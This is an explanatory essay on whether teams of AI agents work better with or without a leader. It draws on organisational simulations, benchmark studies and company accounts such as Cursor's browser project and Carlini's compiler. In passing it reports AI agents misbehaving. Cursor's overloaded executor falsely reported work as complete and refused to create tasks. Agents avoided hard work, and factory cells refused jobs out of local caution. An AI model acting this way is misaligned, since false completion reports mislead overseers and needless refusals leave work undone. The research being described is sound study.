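In *Information exchange and the robustness of organizational networks*, Dodds, Watts and Sabel (2003) simulated organisations whose work does not divide neatly into separate tasks. They started with a tree, which represented the chain of command, and added links that carried information but no authority. Members then sent one another messages through other members. A member with no useful contact passed the message up to a superior.

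In a plain tree, a message from one division to another has to go through the top, so the load collects there. The people at the top are also the ones whose failure cuts off the largest parts of the organisation. The extra links relieve them, but it matters a great deal where the links go. Dodds and colleagues compared five patterns and estimated how large each organisation could become before somebody was overloaded, given the same individual capacity and the same rate of messages:

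- about 1,600 members with links placed at random
- about 1,800 with links only between people who share a direct superior
- about 2,400 with random links between different divisions
- about 5,500 with links concentrated at the top
- about 9,300 with links at every level, but more of them near the top

In a simulated organisation of about 3,900 members, the last pattern needed only about one extra link per member to bring most of the benefit, whereas connecting everybody to everybody would take 7.6 million links. When the simulation removed people from the top down, the organisation with these extra links began to fall apart only after four of its six levels had gone.

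The plain tree was best only when the environment never changed and members had nothing to tell each other. It was best in that case because it uses the fewest links. All five organisations contained a tree, so the simulation does not show how a team with no chain of command would do. It does show that organisations with the same kind of chain of command can differ almost sixfold in the size they can reach, solely because of the links their members have outside that chain.

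### Coordination by bidding

Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, proposed a way for computers to share out work without a permanent leader:

1. A computer with a task announces it to the others, stating who is eligible, what a bid should contain and when bidding closes.
2. Idle computers compare the announcements they have received and bid on the one that suits them best.
3. The computer that made the announcement picks a bidder and awards it the contract.
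4. The winner does the work and reports the result. It may also split the task and announce the parts as new contracts.

Smith tested the idea in a simulated network of sensors that tracked vehicles over a large area. The computers that processed the data needed sensors of different types spread across their areas, while each sensor was designed to favor the nearest processor. Each sensor therefore waited until bidding was about to close, then bid to the nearest processor it had heard from. The processors chose a suitable mix of sensors from the bids, and no central planner had to know where everything was.

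The computer that awards a contract manages it and can cancel it. Its authority ends with the task, and it may be working for another computer at the same time, so the team has no overall leader. A *kombat*, or battalion commander, kept his authority for much longer, and his soldiers had not bid to serve under him. If a contractor breaks down, its manager can detect the failure and announce the task again, and no single failure stops the whole network.

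Bidding also produces messages. If each member announces one task to everybody every 20 steps, each receives 0.05(n − 1) announcements per step, and the team reaches its limit at 401 members, the same size as the team whose leader reads a tenth of the messages. Smith recognised that when the network is busy, most announcements get no bids and only add traffic, so he had idle computers announce that they were available instead. Managers could also send an announcement to only a few likely candidates. He recommended the method for problems that split into fairly independent tasks, which need the least coordination.

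Developers have since adapted the protocol for language models. In the version in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a bid states how long the agent expects to take, how confident it is and what resources it needs. Smith's sensors only had to report their location and equipment. *COALESCE* (2025), a proposal for agents that outsource tasks to one another, notes that language models' skills are hard to measure and their results uncertain, which makes bids harder to compare. An overconfident agent could win the contract without intending to deceive.

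### What the theories assume about motives

Most of the overload argument does not depend on what the members want. In the simulation by Dodds and colleagues, members pass on every message they can. In Garicano's model, hierarchy exists because the right expert is hard to find, whether or not the workers are lazy. Davis and Smith assume problem solvers that are "perfectly willing to accommodate one another", but still expect them to get in each other's way.

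The remedies depend much more on motives. Using subordinates to filter messages works only if they report what matters, including their own failures. This is a case of what economists call the principal–agent problem, in which someone acting on another's behalf may have different aims and withhold information. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that AI agents acting for different users or organisations could pose the same problem. Trotsky was not overloaded with messages from Voroshilov at Tsaritsyn, but Voroshilov decided what to report and did not want to report to him.

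## Do experiments show flat teams of AI agents failing as they grow?

The overload argument should hold for programs as well as people, and programs are much easier to experiment on than armies. A researcher can give the same task to teams with and without an orchestrator, repeat this hundreds of times and keep nearly everything else the same. Researchers published at least five comparisons of roughly this kind in 2025 and 2026.

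As flat teams grew in these experiments, they usually stopped improving and became more expensive to run, but none collapsed because of its size. But most of the experiments did not raise the load on each agent, so they are weaker evidence about overload than their team sizes suggest.

### Three ways to make a team busier

Suppose a developer wants to find the limits of the three agents that added discount codes to an online shop. There are at least three things the developer could increase:

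- The number of agents. Thirty agents now do the job that three did before.
- The work per agent. The same three agents have to deliver ten features an hour instead of one.
- The dependence between tasks. The new features affect one another, so a change to the tax calculation also breaks the receipts and the refunds.

Only the second change is certain to raise the load on each member. Adding agents raises it if they all message one another, but thirty agents that don't communicate each have less to do than the original three. Making tasks depend on one another raises it only if the agents have to communicate to keep their work consistent. Researchers call all three changes "scaling", so it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

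### What coordination costs

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured what it costs agents to work together. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems. Each attempt had a budget of about 4,800 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write, whether one agent or a whole team made it. Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team, in 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement:

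- In an independent team, the agents work alone and a program joins their answers together without comparing them.
- In a decentralised team, every agent talks to every other in rounds of debate until they reach a consensus.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator divides up the task and checks the results, and the workers do not talk to one another.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its workers can also exchange some messages directly.

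The decentralised team is the best example of a flat team here. The independent team is also flat, but its members cannot coordinate.

A single agent needed an average of 7.2 turns of reasoning per task. The decentralised team needed 26.1 turns (263 per cent more), and the centralised team needed 27.7 (285 per cent more). Independent teams needed 58 per cent more turns than the single agent, and hybrid teams needed 515 per cent more.

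So debate among equals added about as much overhead as reporting to an orchestrator. We would expect this in very small teams, because three agents who all talk to one another have three links, and so does an orchestrator with three workers. The flat team's links would increase much faster than the orchestrator's as the teams grew, but Kim and colleagues tested no team of more than nine agents.

Because the token budget was fixed, the extra turns that agents needed to coordinate left fewer tokens for reasoning in each turn. A single agent could use about 670 tokens per turn, while a decentralised team could use about 180. On average, the extra turns barely helped. Decentralised teams succeeded at 47.7 per cent of tasks, single agents at 46.6 per cent, centralised teams at 46.3 per cent and independent teams at only 37 per cent.

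Kim and colleagues also estimate that errors grew 17.2-fold in independent teams, 7.8-fold in decentralised teams and 4.4-fold in centralised ones. These figures, based on the text the agents produced, measure the extra work that coordination failures caused, not the increase in failed tasks. Independent teams failed 63 per cent of tasks, against 53 per cent for single agents.

Checking did prevent some mistakes. The rate at which agents forgot a fact the team had already established was 24.1 per cent in independent teams, 11.2 per cent in decentralised teams and 8.3 per cent in centralised ones. Most of the improvement therefore came from having the work checked at all, and it mattered much less whether the checker was an equal or a superior.

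### More agents for the same work

In a smaller experiment, Kim and colleagues varied team size from one to nine agents, using two of Google's models. With the weaker model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, performance was best at seven agents and then declined. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, decentralised teams peaked with fewer agents, and centralised teams gained little beyond five.

The paper also fits a curve to the number of turns, which rises with roughly the 1.7th power of the number of agents, so doubling the team about triples the turns. By this curve, a team of ten would need about 157 turns. But the curve combines data from flat and hierarchical teams, so it can't show that the number of turns grows faster without a leader.

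The fixed budget probably explains much of the decline. If nine agents share 4,800 tokens equally, each gets about 530, which is only a few paragraphs for reading, reasoning and writing to the other eight. The decline matters to a developer with a fixed budget, but one who buys more tokens along with more agents might get a different result.

*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) reports that performance hardly declined in much larger teams. It covers more than 25,000 runs with eight models and teams of 4 to 256 agents. Dochkina wrote the tasks, and a separate language model marked the answers for accuracy, completeness, coherence and practical usefulness. The marks give a score between 0.25 and 1.

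Teams of eight agents with fixed roles scored 0.954, and teams of 64 scored 0.949 while using only 12 per cent more tokens. In another series, the agents chose their own roles. Teams of 64 scored 0.964 and teams of 256 scored 0.967, a difference well within the range of chance, although the teams of 256 cost 4.6 times as much.

The good results for flat teams of up to 256 agents came from the easiest tasks in the experiment. A typical task, reviewing the security of a programming interface, had three to five steps in a single field, with no dependencies. If 256 people had to review one short document, most of them would soon have nothing to add, and about 45 per cent of the agents did drop out. The result shows that surplus agents do little harm if they can stay out of the way, but not what happens when all 256 have work to do.

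### Work that divides and work that doesn't

The type of task mattered much more than whether the team had a leader. The table shows the average success rates that Kim and colleagues found on five of their six benchmarks.

| Task | One agent | Decentralised team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 60.9% | 63.1% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 66.4% | 62.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | 31.9% |
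| Fixing software | 52.2% | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 33.2% | 28.2% |

The centralised and decentralised teams both did far better than a single agent at financial analysis and far worse at Minecraft, a video game in which players make objects from raw materials. The two teams never differed by more than five percentage points, and the decentralised team did better on three of the five tasks.

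Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read a company's official filings while another reads the news and a third looks at the company's operations, and they need to share only their conclusions. This division of work is close to what Simon called a nearly decomposable system. In Minecraft, each step changes what the player can do next, so a second agent has little to do while the first one works.

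One of the Minecraft tasks was to make a wall from a stone called diorite. A single agent took three turns to look up the recipe, move the stone onto the crafting grid and make the wall. The orchestrator of a centralised team split the task between different agents. One researched the recipe, although looking it up took no time, another checked the inventory, which everybody could already see, and only the third had anything useful to do.

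In this experiment, the orchestrator did worst, relative to a team of equals, on the task whose parts depended most on one another. People often defend hierarchy for such tasks because they think somebody has to coordinate the parts. A single agent working alone did better on this task than any team.

In *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026) found even larger effects from how the work was divided. Their teams always had the same five agents, all using Qwen3-Next-80B. They tested fifteen settings on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, the whole request went to a centralised team, in which a controller planned the work, chose the workers and reviewed their results. At 1, it went to a decentralised team, in which each agent could do the work, split it or pass it to a neighbour. At every setting in between, a coordinator divided the request into smaller units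 and sent each one to one of the two teams by a weighted lottery.

An intermediate setting gave the best average in five of the six cases tested. The detailed results suggest that this was because somebody divided up the request first, rather than because the setting mixed hierarchy and equality. On BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, the fully centralised setting solved 21.7 per cent. The next setting, which added this division, solved 75 per cent. Almost nothing else had changed, since the lottery still gave the centralised team all but about one unit in 5,000.

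Similarly, on MMLU-Pro, a set of questions from many academic subjects, the best setting sent every unit to the decentralised team, so there was no mixture. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that mixing may not have caused the gains. Dividing the work is the most likely explanation, but they can't isolate its effect because the way the coordinator combined the answers also changed.

At the two ends of the scale, where nobody divided the request beforehand, neither form of control won consistently. The decentralised team solved 95.3 per cent of the BBH problems, compared with 21.7 per cent for the centralised team, but on competition mathematics it scored 48.1 per cent to the centralised team's 61.9. Practice may explain part of the decentralised team's success on BBH, because the agents had worked on other BBH problems before the test and that team stores what it learns about each agent's strengths.

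The decentralised team could also perform very differently from one run to the next. After practising on MMLU-Pro questions, it averaged 64.3 per cent on new ones, but one of its two runs scored about 46 per cent and the other about 82 per cent. A developer who saw only one run would get the wrong idea of the team's ability.

Dochkina also varied the tasks. Teams of 32 or 64 agents scored 0.986 on the simplest kind and 0.948 on projects with several interdependent phases, but only 0.614 on problems where a company's chief executive, lawyers and finance director wanted incompatible things and some of the facts were missing. Going from 64 to 256 agents had made no measurable difference, so the kind of problem mattered more than the size of the team. But a single agent might have found the hardest problems just as difficult, so the drop may not be a failure of coordination.

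### What each paper calls flat

The title of Dochkina's paper tells developers to drop the hierarchy, but several other results favour a leader, at least slightly. Differences in what the agents could see and do explain much of this contradiction.

Dochkina reports on four ways of coordinating a team:

- With a coordinator, one agent reads the task and gives the others their roles, and they all work at the same time.
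- In the sequential method, the agents take turns in a fixed order. Each reads the finished work of everyone before it, chooses its own role and may decide to contribute nothing.
- In the broadcast method, all the agents announce what they intend to do and then make their final decisions at the same time.
- In the shared method, which is the most autonomous, the agents can see which roles everybody took in earlier tasks, but they all decide at once.

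In a trial with eight agents and the small model GPT-4.1-mini, the sequential teams scored 0.724, the teams with a coordinator 0.640, the broadcast teams 0.510 and the shared teams, which had full autonomy, 0.503. The sequential teams beat the shared teams by 44 per cent. The teams with a coordinator also beat the shared teams, by 27 per cent, but the paper's title leaves this out.

Dochkina calls the sequential method a hybrid, because the order is set from outside but the roles are not. It is a flat team under the definition used here, since no agent can give another a binding instruction. So the best and worst of the four methods were both flat, and the team with a leader came in between.

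The likely reason is what the agents knew when they chose their roles. In a shared team, two agents may both decide to write the budget because neither can see the other's choice. The fifth agent in a sequential team can see four finished pieces of work and look for what is missing. Dochkina compares this to a sports draft, in which each club picks a player after seeing all the earlier picks. A coordinator can also prevent duplication, but it assigns every role before any work begins and may guess wrong.

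The advantage of taking turns persisted with larger teams and better models. With 16 agents working on projects in several phases, sequential teams using Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.875 and teams with a coordinator scored 0.767, a difference of 14 per cent. With two open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5, the difference was about 12 per cent.

Unlike the orchestrators in Kim and colleagues' experiment, this coordinator did not check the results, so it was closer to a dispatcher than to a battalion commander. The comparison shows that a fixed order can work better than a plan made in advance, but a leader that reads the work and sends back what is wrong might have done better than either.

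Taking turns also gets harder as a team grows. The last of 16 agents reads 15 contributions, and the last of 256 would read 255. The team's total number of readings would rise from 120 to 32,640, as fast as the number of links in a team where everybody talks to everybody. The agents would also have to wait for one another, so a team four times as large should take about four times as long.

As the number of agents grew from 64 to 256, the average time rose only from 10.9 to 13 minutes. This suggests that the agents were not taking turns, although Dochkina does not say which method they used. She may therefore never have tested the method that did best with 16 agents on a team of 256.

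### The right to refuse

A team whose members can turn work down also falls between flat and hierarchical. *When Does Hierarchy Help?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated factory. One plant agent stood above five area agents, which stood above twelve cells where the machines did the work. The agents had to finish ten jobs while machines broke down, queues built up and energy ran short.

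Under central control, the plant agent chose a cell for each job directly. In the hierarchical arrangement, it chose an area, and the area chose a cell. In both arrangements, the cell had to accept the job. In the third, cells could bid for jobs and reject contracts, much as in Smith's protocol, and the software acted as a mediator. In the fourth, which engineers call holonic, a cell could refuse a job, and its area would then try other cells before asking the plant for help.

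The table gives the averages for GPT-5.4 in one of the two software frameworks that Wang and colleagues used.

| Arrangement | Jobs finished, out of 10 | Messages | Runs that stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central control | 9.8 | 118 | 3% |
| Hierarchical | 9.2 | 115 | 13% |
| Bidding | 10.0 | 471 | 0% |
| Holonic | 2.8 | 90 | 93% |

Bidding finished every job, and its jobs were much less late than those under central control, but it needed four times as many messages. With Gemini 3 Flash, it needed only about twice as many. Bidding is the clearest case in these experiments of a flatter arrangement that works well but needs more messages.

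The holonic factory came closest to a collapse. Its cells broke the energy limits about 5 times per run, against 32 under central control, but the factory produced hardly anything. Wang and colleagues attribute this to local caution, since each unit avoided trouble for itself and nothing kept the whole factory moving. The rural districts that kept their rifles in 1918 harmed the front in much the same way.

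This failure has little to do with size, because all four factories had the same number of agents. It also doesn't show that removing the leader makes a factory fail, because the holonic factory still had a plant agent at the top. Cells could refuse work in the bidding factory too, but bidding may have worked better because it looks for a cell willing to take the job, whereas the holonic factory offered jobs to cells that might not be. When the agents used Gemini 3 Flash, the holonic factory finished nine jobs out of ten.

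### Stronger and weaker models

The best-supported finding of Kim and colleagues is that teams help less as the individual agent gets better. If one agent can do about 45 per cent of the tasks in a benchmark, adding others usually brings no improvement and may do harm. The table of results fits this fairly well. One agent scored 35 per cent in financial analysis, where teams made the large gain, and 57 per cent in Minecraft, where they made the large loss.

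The threshold is a rough guide for teams that share a single agent's budget. The full statistical model accounts for only a little over a third of the variation in results, though it correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87 per cent of the combinations held back to test it. Still, if the pattern holds, better AI models will make many teams unnecessary, whether or not they have a leader.

Where developers do use a team, strong models seem to handle choosing their own roles better than weak ones. Dochkina compared agents that chose their own roles with agents that had fixed ones, in teams of eight. With fixed roles, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5, a weaker model, both scored 0.574. With free choice, Claude scored 0.594 and GLM-5 scored 0.519. One reason may be that Claude agents were better at recognising when they had nothing to contribute. They stood aside 8.6 per cent of the time, compared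 with 0.8 per cent for GLM-5 agents.

Gusev made a similar argument about skilled soldiers in 1918, and the Bolsheviks made one about experienced units in their theses of 1919. But a weak model that needs structure doesn't necessarily need a boss. GLM-5 also did better when its agents took turns in a fixed order than when a coordinator assigned their roles.

The leader doesn't have to be the strongest member either. In some web research tests, Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models in the same team. For each of the three companies whose models they tested, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, teams with an orchestrator did better when the strong models were the workers than when the strong model was in charge. With Anthropic's models, a weak orchestrator over strong workers succeeded 42 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for a team of only strong models. But OpenAI's and Google's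 teams did best when every member was strong.

In the simulated factory, a strong model was not enough by itself. GPT-5.4 is a capable model, but in the holonic arrangement it finished fewer than a third as many jobs as Gemini 3 Flash.

### The nearest thing to a test of load

In *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (2026), Venkatesh and Cui gave larger teams more work, aiming for about one task for every five agents. They ran teams of 8 to 512 agents about 98,000 times, on tasks they developed from four benchmarks in coding, planning, reasoning and answering questions. Many of the tasks depended on one another. All the agents in the main experiment used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and each could take in only 4,000 tokens (roughly 3,000 words) at a time.

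This is much closer to the situation the overload argument describes. A larger team had more tasks, more connections between them and more claims to discuss, but each agent could still read only as much as before.

Venkatesh and Cui recorded every time an agent delegated a task, revised a claim, contradicted one or merged several into a single conclusion. They found that the agents opened new lines of argument faster than they could merge them. Small teams in short discussions made about one merger for every five steps that expanded the discussion. The 512-agent teams made about one for every fourteen in their longest discussions.

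The runs with the most intense discussion failed 68 per cent of the time, compared with about 52 per cent for all runs. Failed runs also had more contradictions and fewer mergers than successful ones. This looks very much like the breakdown the overload argument predicts.

But a difficult task may make agents argue more and also make them more likely to fail, even if the arguing does no harm. To test this, Venkatesh and Cui added a rule that automatically stopped the agents from opening new lines of argument and made them combine the existing ones whenever contradictions outnumbered mergers by too much. Success improved by about 2 per cent for question answering in a chain, where each agent talks only to its neighbours, and by about 12 per cent for planning in densely connected networks.

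So unresolved disagreement was probably part of the problem, and it was worst where the most agents could talk to one another. Some of the gain may come from the extra work of summarising. Either way, the remedy was a rule that applied to every agent, and none had to become the leader.

Teams did somewhat better in a hierarchical network. With GPT-4o-mini they succeeded 53 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent when every agent could talk to every other, 47 per cent in a star and 43 per cent in a chain. The hierarchical network also had a small lead with each of the three other models tested. But the star, in which agents communicate through one central agent, did no better than the fully connected network. The instructions for these networks set out who talks to whom, so the comparison concerns communication links more than authority.

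These success rates also combine all team sizes from 8 to 512, so they don't show whether the fully connected teams fell further behind as they grew. The rates are compatible with a five-point gap at every size, which would mean growth did those teams no particular harm. They are also compatible with no gap at 8 agents and a fifteen-point gap at 512, which would strongly support the overload argument.

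The factory experiment tested its agents under three pressures: many possible routes for each job, areas that competed for the same resources, and decisions that came late enough to cause conflicts. The main results average the three, so they don't show which arrangement handles each pressure best. However, Wang and colleagues report that central control got much worse as the factory became more complex. This is the other half of the overload argument, that the leader becomes the bottleneck.

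The evidence so far suggests that large and busy teams do get overloaded, but it doesn't establish that a team of equals reaches its limit before a team with a leader. A direct test would not be hard to design. Researchers could give twelve agents the same model and tools, and send them customer requests at increasing rates, such as one, two and then five a minute, with enough tokens for each request. They would run the team once as equals and once with an agent whose decisions bind the others, much as Agachan and colleagues changed a single authority link. They would measure how long customers waited, how often the agents contradicted one another and how many requests they got right. If the equals began to fall behind at three requests a minute and the team with a leader at six, the result would support the overload argument.

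## What happened when developers ran large agent teams with and without a leader?

Several companies have described how large teams of agents worked with and without a leader on real projects, which lasted from a few hours to a few weeks. Their accounts are weaker evidence than experiments, because a company usually tries one arrangement at a time and has no control group. Each company also sells the models or tools it wrote about, which is a reason to be careful with the successes it reported, though it had little to gain by inventing failures.

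### Twenty equal agents and one lock

Around the end of 2025, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, set a team of agents to build a web browser from scratch. Wilson Lin, the engineer behind the project, described the first attempt in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* in January 2026. All the agents had equal rank and coordinated through one shared file. Each agent read the file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. A lock let only one agent change the file at a time, so that no two would claim the same task.

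Agents held the lock for too long or forgot to release it. Some crashed while holding it, some tried to take it when they already had it, and some changed the file without it. Twenty agents did only as much work as two or three and spent most of their time waiting. In a fuller account the next month, *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin added that the agents didn't understand what holding the lock meant and that more instructions didn't help.

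The agents must have used the lock badly. Suppose a job takes an agent one hour, and the agent holds the lock for six minutes of that hour. Only ten agents can then use the file each hour, so a team of twenty does the work of ten. If the lock was the only limit, agents in a team that did the work of two or three must have held it for 20 to 30 minutes per job, when claiming a task should take seconds.

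Cursor then removed the lock. Agents could read the file freely, and a change failed only if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This reduced the waiting, but the agents were still confused and still avoided difficult tasks, making small, safe changes instead. No agent took responsibility for a hard problem or for making a whole feature work, and the project went for long periods without progress.

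The waiting had little to do with equality, because a leader who had to approve every claim and took half an hour over each would have delayed the team just as much. But the agents kept avoiding hard tasks after the lock was gone, so the lock can't be the whole explanation. The cells in the simulated factory that could refuse jobs were similarly cautious.

### Did the agents need a leader or just a job?

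Cursor's next design gave the agents different roles. A planner worked out what to build, and an executor oversaw the work and gave tasks to workers. When the executor had finished, a judge decided whether the team should run another cycle. Lin reports that this solved many of the coordination problems.

In the popular account of the Soviet and Chinese armies, a team of equals fails and its creators put somebody in charge. That sequence fits Cursor much better than it fits either army.

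However, the new design changed at least three things at once. The browser was now divided into tasks, each agent was solely responsible for its own job, and the executor could direct the workers. Only the third change gave one agent authority over others. Cursor was also moving to newer models during these months, which may have helped.

The design Cursor eventually settled on suggests that dividing the work and giving each agent a job mattered more than the power to give orders. Its main planner writes tasks without knowing which worker, if any, will pick them up. Workers talk to nobody while they work, then send the planner a single report with their results and concerns. The planner rarely has to overrule anybody, but it still decides what the work is, which the equal agents had failed to do for themselves.

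Lin does not describe testing a team of equals in which each agent had its own named part of the browser. That comparison would have been useful because, if those agents had taken on the hard tasks, it would have shown that the problem was a lack of roles.

### Too much for one leader

Putting an agent in charge brought problems of its own, and Cursor went through several designs.

| Design | Who chose the tasks | Why Cursor changed it |
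|---|---|---|
| Equal agents with a lock | Each agent | Agents spent most of their time waiting |
| Equal agents without a lock | Each agent | Agents were confused and avoided hard tasks |
| Planner, executor, workers and judge | The planner, in advance | The slowest worker held up the rest, and the plan could not adapt |
| One executor and its workers | The executor, as it went along | The executor had too much to do |
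| Planners, subplanners and workers | Each planner, for its own part | It ran well for a week on the browser but later failed on another project |

The single executor shows how a leader can become a bottleneck. It had to plan, do research, assign tasks, check on workers, review and edit code, merge the results and decide when the project was finished. It began to pause at random, did the workers' jobs itself, refused to create more than a few tasks, and reported that the work was complete when it wasn't. Lin concluded that it was overwhelmed.

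Cursor's solution was to let a planner hand part of its area to a subplanner, which could divide that part again. This is the tree from the overload argument, in which each level passes up only what the level above needs.

Cursor also removed a level of control, an agent called the integrator that checked and merged all the workers' output. Hundreds of workers had to wait for it, and they could resolve conflicts themselves.

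A rule could cause the same kind of jam. When Cursor required every change to be free of errors, a single typo could halt the whole project, and many agents would rush to fix it and get in one another's way. Cursor therefore allowed small errors and relied on other agents to correct them soon afterwards, which reduced the need for coordination. Lin says the error rate stayed low and steady.

The final system ran for a week without human help and made up to about 1,000 changes an hour. Lin told the software developer Simon Willison that about 2,000 agents were running at the peak (Willison, 2026, *Wilson Lin on FastRender*). Each machine ran about 300 agents, so the project would have needed about seven machines. Cursor's staff made the largest divisions of the work themselves, splitting the browser into areas and giving each machine its own area and planners.

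The agents produced a working prototype that could display Wikipedia and CNN, though slowly. One agent had switched off JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, because other agents were still building support for it.

### When the planners stopped working

The same arrangement of planners and workers later broke down on a different project. In July 2026, Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* described an attempt to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from 835 pages of documentation. Cursor ran its old system and a new one, both with planners and workers, using the same models and time limit, and scored them on tests the agents did not know about.

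The two runs that used the model Grok 4.5 differed greatly. A merge conflict occurs when agents make incompatible changes to the same piece of code.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | Under two hours, until Cursor paused it | Four hours |
| Merge conflicts | More than 70,000 | Fewer than 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the worst file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate components | 54, three of them for the same database language | 9 |

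The old system's worst failure was that planners with no information about each other designed the same thing in different ways, each acting within its authority over its own part of the work. A higher planner could have settled the matter, but only if it had detected the duplication. Unlike the planners, two Chinese regiments of the same grade could see each other when they met on the road, though they too needed a headquarters above them to decide between them.

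Cursor's changes included a new system for storing code, which can take about 1,000 updates a second and shows collisions as soon as they happen. The company made several changes at once, so it is hard to tell which helped most. But both versions had a hierarchy, so hierarchy can't explain why one worked and the other collapsed.

The old system did less badly with other models. With Claude Fable 5 as the planner, the old system eventually passed every test, but it needed 64,305 lines of code, while the new system did the same job in 9,908.

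Lin suspects that dividing agents into planners and workers helps mainly because each agent has less to keep in memory. An agent that does everything has to keep both the overall plan and the details of its current task in its context window. When the work is divided, each agent sees only one of the two, which leaves it room to do its own part well. If so, separating the two kinds of work would help even if planners could only make suggestions.

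The division also saves money. A team that used GPT-5.5 for both roles cost $10,565. A team with Claude Opus 4.8 as planner and the cheaper Composer 2.5 as workers cost $1,339 and produced work of similar quality. Kim and colleagues found the opposite in web research, where strong models were more useful as workers. Cursor has not tested weak planners with strong workers, so the two results may reflect different tasks.

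### Sixteen agents without an orchestrator

In February 2026, a few weeks after Cursor's first report, *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, described a leaderless team that worked. Carlini gave 16 Claude Opus 4.6 agents two weeks to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. The agents had no orchestrator and could not send one another messages.

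The agents shared their code through Git, a program that stores code and records every change to it. They divided up the work in three steps:

1. An agent claims a task by adding a small text file, named after the task, to a shared folder. If another agent tries to claim the same task, Git makes it choose a different one.
2. The agent does the work, merges its changes with everybody else's and deletes the text file.
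3. A new session starts with an empty memory, and the agent looks for another task.

These text files are locks, like the one that had caused Cursor so much trouble. Cursor's agents shared one lock for the whole task list, so an agent that forgot to release it blocked the other nineteen agents. Carlini's agents had a separate lock for each task, so an agent that forgot to delete its text file would block only that task.

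The agents usually picked whatever problem seemed most obvious. This worked because Carlini had spent most of his effort on automatic tests. An agent can see from a test what needs fixing and whether the fix worked, so nobody has to assign the job or judge the result. With hundreds of failing tests, each agent could pick a different one. When the compiler passed 99 per cent of the tests, each agent moved on to a different piece of existing software and tried to make it compile.

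The team got stuck compiling the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Compiling the kernel is one huge task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote one another's changes.

A leader could have given the bug to one agent and told the rest to leave it alone. That would have prevented the overwriting, but the other fifteen would have had nothing to do on the kernel until the bug was fixed. Carlini instead divided the task by using GCC, an established compiler he knew to be reliable, to compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the new compiler to compile the rest.

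If the new compiler compiles 64 files and the kernel doesn't work, at least one of those files must be causing the failure. The agent can switch half of them back to GCC and try again, and if only one file is at fault, the agent will find it in six rounds. Meanwhile, other agents test other files and find different bugs. Some bugs appeared only when the new compiler compiled both files in a particular pair, and finding those took another technique.

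The finished compiler had 100,000 lines of code, cost just under $20,000 and could build a working Linux. Chris Lattner, who has designed several programming languages and compilers, called it "a competent textbook implementation" in a review that Willison quotes. The compiler still relied on GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, because the code it generated for that stage was almost twice the permitted size. Near the end, new features often broke old ones. Carlini tried hard to fix these problems and concluded that the model had nearly reached its limit.

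Two leaderless teams of almost the same size got different results. One failed, and the other built a compiler. The lack of a leader can't explain the difference, because neither team had one. The teams used different locks, tests and models and worked on different projects, and any of these could explain it.

Carlini's agents also got a good deal of direction from him, though none of them could give another an order. He wrote the tests, added stricter checks when agents began to break one another's work, and found the way round the kernel problem. He gave some agents special jobs, such as removing duplicate code, making the compiler faster or writing documentation.

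Opus 4.6 did much worse on a project that was harder to divide. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes teams of 10 to 80 agents that had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Some teams had to organise themselves, some had set roles, and some had a chief executive agent whose assignments the others had to accept. All the games were bad, and how the team was organised hardly mattered.

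The model and the size of the team mattered more than whether it had a leader. As teams using Opus 4.6 grew, a much smaller share of their proposed changes made it into the game, and 80 agents proposed 980 changes but dealt with few of them. Teams using newer models got most of their changes in. With two of those models, this was largely because agents kept to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files extensively and still merged most of their work. These results are averages across the three kinds of team, so growth probably hurt teams with a chief executive too.

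### A thousand agents and one lead

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, according to which no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians had known a proof since 1995, but nobody had written out every step in a form a computer could check until dozens of agents did so in 11 days.

The agents' first attempts failed because they lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic solved this by moving them to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared map of the proof. The map links each statement to the smaller statements it depends on, so an agent can look up what still needs proving. Anthropic did not mention a lead agent in its announcement. A researcher occasionally set priorities, for example by asking the agents to finish a particular theorem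 soon.

Agents also corrected one another. Anthropic's timeline of the project, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, describes an agent that had planned part of the proof around a false claim about certain series. Another agent pointed out the mistake, and the first checked it, agreed and gave up its plan. Nobody had to give an order, because either agent could work out who was right. The agents that disagreed about whether to subtract a discount before or after tax cannot settle it this way, because both calculations are correct and somebody has to choose.

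Two months later Anthropic repeated the proof with 1,000 agents and an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, this time with a hierarchy. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Barry Zhang, Tianyi Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes one lead agent and 999 helpers. Anthropic told the lead to split up the problem and assign the parts, and told the helpers to expect work from the lead and ask it if a task was unclear. It gave the team no other structure. Its only guidance on the mathematics was a one-sentence sketch of the classical proof and a set of definitions, intermediate steps and earlier results to start from.

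The team finished in 28.7 hours. It wrote a proof one-seventh as long as the first and used a third as many tokens.

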